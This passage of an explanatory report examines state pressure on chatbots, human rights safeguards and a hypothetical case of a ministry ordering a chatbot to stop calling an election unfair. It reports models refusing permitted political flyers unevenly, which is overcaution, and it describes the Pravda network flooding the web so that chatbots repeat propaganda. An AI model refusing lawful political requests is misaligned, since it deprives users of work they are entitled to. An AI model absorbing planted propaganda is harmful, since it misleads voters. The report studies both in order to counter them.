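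An American chatbot may therefore describe the government more favorably to a Turkmen or Uzbek speaker than to an English speaker, even if that government has never contacted the chatbot's developer.

### Four reasons a model might refuse

A model might decline to write a flyer because its developer is complying with a law, because of its training data, because its developer wants it to avoid politics, or because it has learned to avoid putting users in danger. Each explanation predicts different results:

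| Possible cause | Useful test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Legal compliance | Compare versions from before and after a rule, or the official app with the same open model on a foreign server | Refusals rise on the subjects the rule covers, or occur only in the app |
| Training data | Change the language of the question, and test the model before post-training | The slant changes with the language and is present before post-training |
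| General caution about politics | Request criticism of leaders in many kinds of country | The model refuses at similar rates everywhere |
| Caution about the user's safety | Say that the user lives in Australia, or ask for private notes instead of a flyer | Refusals fall |

If an open Chinese model still refuses a request when it runs on a foreign server, the restriction is in the model's weights, but the reason for it could still be a Chinese law. The Oversight Board ran DeepSeek-R1 on American and other foreign infrastructure, and the model refused 30 per cent of the critical requests about restrictive places, exactly the same share as Llama 4 Maverick, an American model. The two models differed in details, such as DeepSeek's consistent opposition to protests in China.

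The evidence that legal compliance explains refusals is fairly strong for Chinese models. Their refusals concentrate on subjects that the state censors, the law requires developers to restrict those subjects, and the regulator has reported making companies do it. The evidence is weak for American models, because foreign insult laws didn't apply to a tester in Australia, and the models' responses often conflicted with Turkey's law while complying with Thailand's.

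Training data explains favourable answers better than it explains refusals. Waight and colleagues found clear differences in tone between languages, while Pan and Xu found that language affected refusals much less than the model's country of origin did. This makes sense, because a model mostly learns when to decline during post-training. The effects of training data and post-training are still hard to separate. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* points out that a developer's region affects its choice of data, the languages it supports and its moderation rules all at once.

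General caution could explain why GPT-5.2 refused almost equally often in both groups, and why the refusal rate for opinions was 41 per cent in each. It can't explain why Claude Sonnet 4 wrote every requested flyer against Donald Trump but none against Xi Jinping.

Caution about safety most plausibly explains many of the American models' uneven refusals. Several replies included warnings that a flyer could put people at risk. A model's stated reasons are unreliable, but this explanation also fits the frequent mention of risk in the opinion answers. Because a model receives only text, the tester's Australian address would not have affected the answers unless the service passed it on. Without it, a request for a flyer against the King of Thailand could have come from a student in Bangkok, who might go to prison for handing it out.

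If safety is the reason, the Thai law still affects the result. It makes criticism dangerous, reports of prosecutions enter the training data, and a model that has learned to avoid danger refuses the request, without any official having to contact the developer. It would be more sensible for the model to warn the student about the law and then write the flyer, or at least to ask where the student plans to hand it out. An experiment that changed only the user's stated location would be easy to run and would show how much of the gap safety explains.

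### When chatbots repeat Russian propaganda

A chatbot that writes whatever users request, or trusts whatever it finds online, can also serve a government. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, reported that ten leading chatbots had repeated false claims from the Pravda network in 33 per cent of its tests. The network's roughly 150 websites republish pro-Kremlin material in many languages. NewsGuard concluded that Russia was flooding the web with text for AI systems to absorb, a practice known as LLM grooming.

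Alyukov and colleagues disputed this in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review* in August 2025. In their smaller test of four chatbots, only 5 per cent of answers repeated Russian disinformation and 8 per cent referred to Pravda sites. The references appeared mostly in answers about obscure subjects that reputable outlets had barely covered. Alyukov and colleagues call these gaps data voids and think they explain the results better than grooming does.

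The two percentages measure different things. NewsGuard started with false claims that the network had already spread, and some of its prompts imitated a user who wanted help spreading them. This method is good for finding weaknesses, but it overstates how often an ordinary user would encounter the claims. The smaller study's results for ordinary questions are more reassuring, but it tested few of them.

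The explanations are also compatible. A propagandist gains most by publishing on subjects nobody else has covered, because a chatbot that searches for an invented story about a Ukrainian village may find only the propagandist's version. A researcher could test this by comparing the chatbot's answers before and after a reliable outlet publishes a correction. If one good article fixes the answer, the main problem was a lack of good sources. If the chatbot keeps repeating the false version because hundreds of copies outnumber the correction, the flooding is itself part of the problem. Repeating the questions with web search turned off would show whether the model had also learned the claim in training.

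Developers can remove propaganda before training. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes how the developers of an open language model filtered its Russian-language data by source and topic. They argue that Russian text on subjects such as LGBT rights mostly reflects the state's position because the law suppresses other views. They also cite the work of Latvia's media council, which restricts access to domains linked to Russian state media.

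This is a reasonable answer to a real distortion, and the developers explain what they did. But a filter that relies on a government's list of unacceptable sources partly resembles China's checks on training data. If the government added outlets that criticise it to the list, the model would lose their reporting too, and users would see no refusal to alert them that something was missing.

Propaganda accounts for only some of the false political information that chatbots give. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that the company Forum AI asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news, and that nearly 36 per cent of their answers about elections contained at least one factual error. A wrong polling date harms a voter equally whether it comes from propaganda or from the model's own error, and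 a developer can correct it without deciding which government's views to trust.

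## Safeguards proposed by human rights bodies

Tests can show that a chatbot protects one leader more than another, but they can't stop an official from pressing a company to make it do so. Human rights bodies have proposed safeguards against such pressure, many of them originally for newspapers and social media. The proposals address vaguely worded requirements, governments that judge claims about themselves, pressure the public never sees, and companies that give in too easily.

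### Defining the harm

The *Joint Declaration on Freedom of Expression and “Fake News”, Disinformation and Propaganda* (2017) called on states to abolish general bans on "false news" or "non-objective information". Bans this vague can't meet the three-part test for restrictions on expression, and the right to free expression isn't limited to correct statements. The declaration was signed by the four officials who monitor free expression for the UN, the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), the Organization of American States and the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights.

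Irene Khan, the UN Special Rapporteur on freedom of expression until 2026, argued in a 2021 report to the UN Human Rights Council that a state may restrict a false statement only if it shows a close and concrete connection between the statement and a harm that human rights law recognises, such as damage to public health. Many of the laws in the report used "false", "fake" or "biased" without explaining them. Singapore's law on online falsehoods defines a false statement as one that is "false or misleading", which does not help a developer work out which statements count as false.

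Khan would let election laws forbid falsehoods about electoral integrity if the ban were narrow and temporary and left room for political debate. During the 30 days before an election, such a law might prohibit chatbots from giving wrong information about when, where and how to vote. A developer could check compliance by asking its chatbot about 500 polling stations and comparing the answers with the official list.

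The same four offices extended their advice to AI in October 2025, in the *Joint Declaration on AI, Freedom of Expression and Media Freedom*. They want any restriction to exempt political commentary and satire. The Global Network Initiative recommends that governments limit output rules to illegal content and avoid controlling training data to control answers. A rule on training data can exclude thousands of harmless articles where an output rule could target a single false claim. Retraining a model is also difficult, so the damage may continue after the rule is repealed.

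Penalties matter as well as definitions, because heavy penalties lead developers to make their models refuse too many requests. Khan would reserve criminal law for the worst cases of incitement to violence, hatred or discrimination. Media Rights Agenda's *Landmark UN Human Rights Council Resolution* (2026) describes a resolution that urges governments to stop imprisoning people for media offences.

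This advice doesn't bind governments. Special rapporteurs don't speak for the UN, as Dawn's *Freedom of expression ‘shrinking dangerously’* (2026) notes, and the OSCE states on its page for the 2017 declaration that it doesn't necessarily endorse the text. But the rapporteurs are interpreting a treaty that binds its members, and some courts have reached similar conclusions. Khan cites judges in Uganda, Zambia and Zimbabwe who found laws against false information unconstitutional, and a West African regional court that ordered the Gambia to repeal its false-news offence.

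In July 2026, the UN Human Rights Council warned against using disinformation as a pretext for censorship, "including through vague and overly broad laws", in its resolution *Role of States in countering the negative impact of disinformation* (2026). It also asked the UN human rights office to study how people use AI to spread disinformation. The Council adopted the resolution by consensus, according to Media Rights Agenda's *UN Human Rights Council Urges Governments to Respect, Protect Freedom of Expression* (2026). A government can join a consensus without changing any of its laws, so this is weak evidence of what states will do. The draft's 40 sponsors did not include the United States, China, India, Russia, Saudi Arabia or the UAE.

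### Taking the decision away from ministers

Even a precise rule can protect a government if that government decides when someone has broken it. Under the 2017 declaration, an intermediary should be liable for users' content only if it intervenes in that content or disobeys a removal order from an independent body, such as a court. Khan adds that governments shouldn't make companies decide what is legal, and that the law should limit regulators' powers and guarantee their independence.

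The liability rule doesn't fit chatbots neatly, because a chatbot writes its own answers. An equivalent rule would make the company liable for a kind of political answer only after a court had found it unlawful and told the company to stop. Until then, the company could expect almost no penalty for a leaflet its chatbot wrote, so it would have little reason to refuse thousands of lawful requests. The Global Network Initiative wants independent courts to decide who is responsible for illegal AI content. Waiting for a court ruling suits disputed political claims, but a company should block sexual images of children without one.

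The four rapporteurs also reject any content filter that a government imposes and users can't control. By that standard, a parent could switch on a chatbot's filter for violent material, but a ministry couldn't require the chatbot to block a list of political keywords.

Rules against excessive refusal also need an independent judge. Khan describes a Polish proposal that would have made platforms restore posts if a largely government-controlled body found them lawful. A similar body for chatbots could fine a company for refusing to write the ruling party's leaflets while ignoring its refusals to write the opposition's.

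Courts have sometimes checked government efforts to control false information. Indian judges struck down the government's fact-check unit, and an Indonesian court ruled that an internet shutdown in Papua, which the government had justified as a way to stop fake news, was excessive and unnecessary. Laws can lose their safeguards when other countries copy them. Khan notes that Germany's 2018 law on illegal posts didn't prohibit disinformation, yet governments elsewhere cited it to support rules for removing "fake news" without a judicial order.

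### Notices, public records and national limits

Independent courts can't review government pressure that nobody knows about, so the Oversight Board asks AI companies to disclose government requests that affect a model at any stage from training to the finished service. It also wants them to publish a policy on demands that conflict with human rights law. When a legal restriction, a company policy or official pressure shapes an answer, the Board wants the user to get a notice that identifies the restriction and the country it comes from. In a 2021 report, Khan similarly told companies to "refrain from making deals behind closed doors".

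Social media companies have already tried some of these safeguards voluntarily. Meta, Google and X publish information about government requests. In 2024, on the Oversight Board's recommendation, Meta began telling users when it had removed their posts at a government's request, and it published evidence that the notices had reached them.

A chatbot company would have to adapt these safeguards. A platform can count the posts it removes, but a chatbot company could change a million answers by adding one instruction to a system prompt. A useful report would therefore include the instruction, the name of the government that asked for it and an estimate of how many answers it affected.

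The notice should also come from the company's records rather than the model, since a model's account of why it refused is unreliable. If a filter enforces a court order, software can attach the order's details whenever the filter blocks an answer. That is much harder when the restriction is in the model's weights, because even the developer may not know what caused a particular refusal. The developer could still publish a general statement that it had trained the model to comply with a certain law.

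The Board describes geo-blocking as a less restrictive way for platforms to comply with national laws that conflict with human rights standards, and a chatbot company could filter responses by location in the same way. Someone in Brisbane who asked for a flyer against the Saudi government would then get one, even if Saudi law prohibited it. This works only if the company knows roughly where the user is. It often won't know when another business has built an app on its model, because the request comes from that business's server. The Board wants developers to give such businesses standard documentation so that they can find out which restrictions come with the model.

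### What companies should do without an order

Under the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, companies should look for and reduce harm to people's rights. Principle 19 covers harm that reaches people through a company's business partner, such as a bank whose chatbot runs on the company's model. The principles aren't legally binding, but governments and companies widely accept them as the standard.

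An annex to the Global Network Initiative's brief turns them into a procedure for AI companies. A company should:

- document each government intervention and have a policy for officials who won't put a demand in writing;
- check whether the demand is lawful and necessary, read it as narrowly as possible, and challenge it if it goes too far;
- report regularly to its board, and tell affected users where the law allows.

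Companies that join the Initiative commit to its principles and accept independent assessments of how they apply them. The Initiative has no power over anyone else. Google and Meta belonged to the working group behind the brief, but OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek did not.

This procedure is of little use when a model refuses without a government demand. Suzor, who co-authored the Oversight Board's test, writes in *An Export We Don't Want* that inadequate company checks could explain many of the test's refusals. A developer could look for such refusals before launch by asking the model for the same leaflet about each of 50 leaders. If the model wrote 48 and refused the two about kings who imprison their critics, the developer could retrain it to write those too, with a warning about the legal risk.

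The Board's rulings on individual posts bind Meta, but its advice to AI developers is not binding. The four rapporteurs would make some of that advice compulsory. In the 2025 declaration, they ask states to require human rights checks, with independent scrutiny, at every stage of an AI system's life, and to buy AI only from companies that carry out these checks. CADE's *UN rights office calls for stronger human rights checks on AI systems* reports that the UN human rights office also considers procurement a major gap and recommends public registers of the AI systems governments use. Such a purchasing rule could require a supplier to disclose the results of its leaflet tests without requiring it to promise that the model is neutral.

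State-funded models need separate safeguards, since the government may be the developer, the customer and the regulator. The rapporteurs want public consultation and independent oversight for any public investment in AI. In Abu Dhabi or Riyadh, the government would have to let outsiders test whether the national model can produce criticism of the government that owns it.

### The Council of Europe's AI convention

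The Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence creates legal duties specifically about AI. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened it for signature in September 2024. A state that becomes a party must make sure that AI systems respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law throughout their life cycle. It must assess and reduce risks, provide effective oversight, and give people remedies when an AI system violates their rights. It must also protect people's ability to take part in public debate and form opinions freely.

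A citizen could cite these duties against a ministry that ordered a chatbot to suppress criticism. The convention fully covers public authorities and companies acting for them, but each state chooses how to deal with other private companies. States don't have to apply it to activities that protect national security, and many governments cite national security when they restrict political speech. The convention has no court of its own, although citizens of Council of Europe members can bring cases to the European Court of Human Rights.

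The first signatories of the Council of Europe's convention on AI included the EU, the United Kingdom, the United States, Israel, Norway and Georgia. Canada, Japan, Switzerland and Ukraine signed in 2025. China, India, Russia, Saudi Arabia and the UAE were not among the signatories. Signing expresses support, but the convention's duties apply only to states that ratify it. They take effect only after five signatories have ratified, including three Council of Europe members.

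### A ministry orders a chatbot to stop calling an election unfair

Suppose a governing party wins an election with 52 per cent of the vote. Opposition parties complain that state television ignored them and that officials disqualified two of their candidates. A foreign company's chatbot describes these complaints when users ask about the election, and writes leaflets calling the election unfair. A week after the vote, an information ministry official phones the company and tells it to stop the chatbot from calling the election unfair.

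**Legal basis.** The company asks for a written order that names a law. The ministry sends an order citing a ban on "false information about elections". Nobody disputes that the disqualifications happened, and calling them "unfair" is a judgment, so the company can reasonably reply that the ban doesn't apply. The order also has no end date, and it covers the debate that Khan doesn't want election laws to restrict.

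The ministry then points out that the chatbot told some users that 30 polling stations never opened. Opposition observers were at all 30 and confirm that the stations opened. The company should correct this mistake at once, without waiting for an order, and it can still let the model call the election unfair.

**Independent review.** The ministry has to take the rest of its complaint to court, and the chatbot keeps answering while the case is pending. The ministry submits the election commission's certificate, which establishes the official result but not whether the television coverage was balanced or the disqualifications were justified. The ministry also argues that the leaflets could bring crowds onto the streets, but a peaceful crowd isn't a harm that justifies censorship. If one leaflet urged people to burn down the commission's offices, the judge could ban only that leaflet.

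Judges make mistakes, so suppose this one upholds the order for 14 days, until a full hearing.

The company adds a filter for users in that country instead of retraining the model. Users there who ask for the leaflet see a notice that a court has temporarily barred the service from calling the election unfair. The notice gives the case number, the date the order ends and instructions for challenging the decision. The company reads the order narrowly, so the chatbot can still describe the disqualifications and the opposition's complaints. Users in other countries still get the whole leaflet.

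On the same day, the company publishes the order, its reply and a note of the original telephone call. A week later, it reports that the filter has changed 80,000 answers. Journalists can now ask the minister why the government needed the order.

The company and a user who received the notice both appeal. The user's appeal could be decisive where courts don't let foreign companies rely on the right to free speech, as an Indian court held in ruling against X. A higher court overturns the order on day 12. The company removes the filter and repeats its earlier leaflet requests to check that the refusals have stopped. Voters have still gone 12 days without the leaflet, perhaps long enough to miss the deadline for contesting the result.

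Without the safeguards, the company might have added a line to the system prompt after the phone call. The user would have received a vague refusal, and no court would have known about it.

### Where the safeguards can fail

That outcome depended on a court willing to overrule the government. A Russian court imprisoned Ilya Yashin over an account of the killings in Bucha that the Defence Ministry denied. A judge who deferred to officials in the same way would accept the election commission's certificate. The safeguards would then make the order look more legitimate than it was, because the ministry that issued it could say it had been independently reviewed.

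Supporters can reply that some of the proposals don't need local courts. A company based elsewhere can publish an order it receives and limit the restriction to the country that issued it. Regional courts can also help, as the Gambian case suggests, if the government obeys them. These replies are sound, but the measures help people outside the country more than those inside it. In a final report in June 2026, Khan argued that human rights law has no gaps and that political will is missing, according to Media Rights Agenda's *UN Special Rapporteur Warns of 'Crisis of Expression'*. That explanation fits here, but it is of little practical help to users in places like Moscow.

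Disclosing a government order may itself be a crime. The Global Network Initiative advises companies to notify users only where the law permits, and it asks managers to consider the safety and liberty of their staff. A company can't responsibly publish a secret order if its employees in the country might go to prison for it. But before any order arrives, it can publish the laws that apply to its service and explain how it handles demands. It could also report the total number of orders where that is legal. Users would then know that restrictions exist, but not which answers the restrictions had changed.

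Companies may also find it easier to comply quietly. Khan cites a report that Vietnamese authorities took Facebook's servers in the country offline, making the service unusable for seven weeks. Facebook then reportedly agreed to remove far more "anti-State" content and closed the accounts of many human rights defenders. If a chatbot company gave in to similar pressure, it would be harder to notice because no accounts would be closed.

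A company that leaves the country would avoid complicity, but its users might have only state-approved chatbots left. It may serve them better by staying under a narrow, published restriction, provided it sets a limit beyond which it would leave. Governments also find it harder to isolate one company if several have agreed to refuse the same kinds of demand. The company's home country can help by requiring it to disclose foreign demands, so that quiet compliance carries a legal risk too. But home governments also press companies about political answers, as Missouri's attorney general did, so a disclosure law should cover requests from the home government as well.

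Some governments don't need to order companies to restrict their models, because the companies do it themselves. A Chinese developer writes its own list of questions to refuse, and a nervous company elsewhere may do something similar after reading about a prosecution. Rules that limit government orders don't cover these decisions. Regular outside testing can at least detect their effects, and the 2025 declaration calls on states to set up bodies that test how generative AI affects free expression and publish what they find. A body run by the ministry that wanted the refusals would be useless, so universities and civil society groups also need access to the models.

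### Fakes that appear just before a vote

Careful review may not finish before an election is over. If a fake recording of a candidate withdrawing from the race appears on Friday evening and polls open on Sunday morning, a court that takes a month to rule will do so after the result is final.

Some countries require courts to rule quickly on false claims that could distort a vote. Under a 2018 French law, which applies during the three months before a national election, a judge has 48 hours to rule on requests to stop such claims from spreading on a mass scale online. In the first case, in 2019, a Paris court refused to make Twitter remove the interior minister's exaggerated claim that protesters had attacked a hospital. A fast procedure therefore doesn't have to favour removal, but a 48-hour deadline would be too slow in the example above, where the polls open in 38 hours.

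An independent election authority could fill the gap with a short emergency order requiring companies to stop generating or repeating the claim that the candidate had withdrawn. The order would take effect immediately and expire after 12 hours unless a duty judge confirmed it. The authority would publish the order straight away, and the candidate could appear in public to show that the claim was false. Companies could add a correction in the meantime without an order.

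The power to issue emergency orders is dangerous because a wrongful order on the eve of a vote does damage that an appeal can't undo. It should cover only claims that can be checked within hours, such as whether a candidate is still running or a polling station is open. Developers can prepare for most fake voting notices months ahead, which leaves few cases for emergency orders. The ministry's order about claims of an unfair election wouldn't qualify, since fairness is a matter of judgment and the government has every opportunity to answer its critics.
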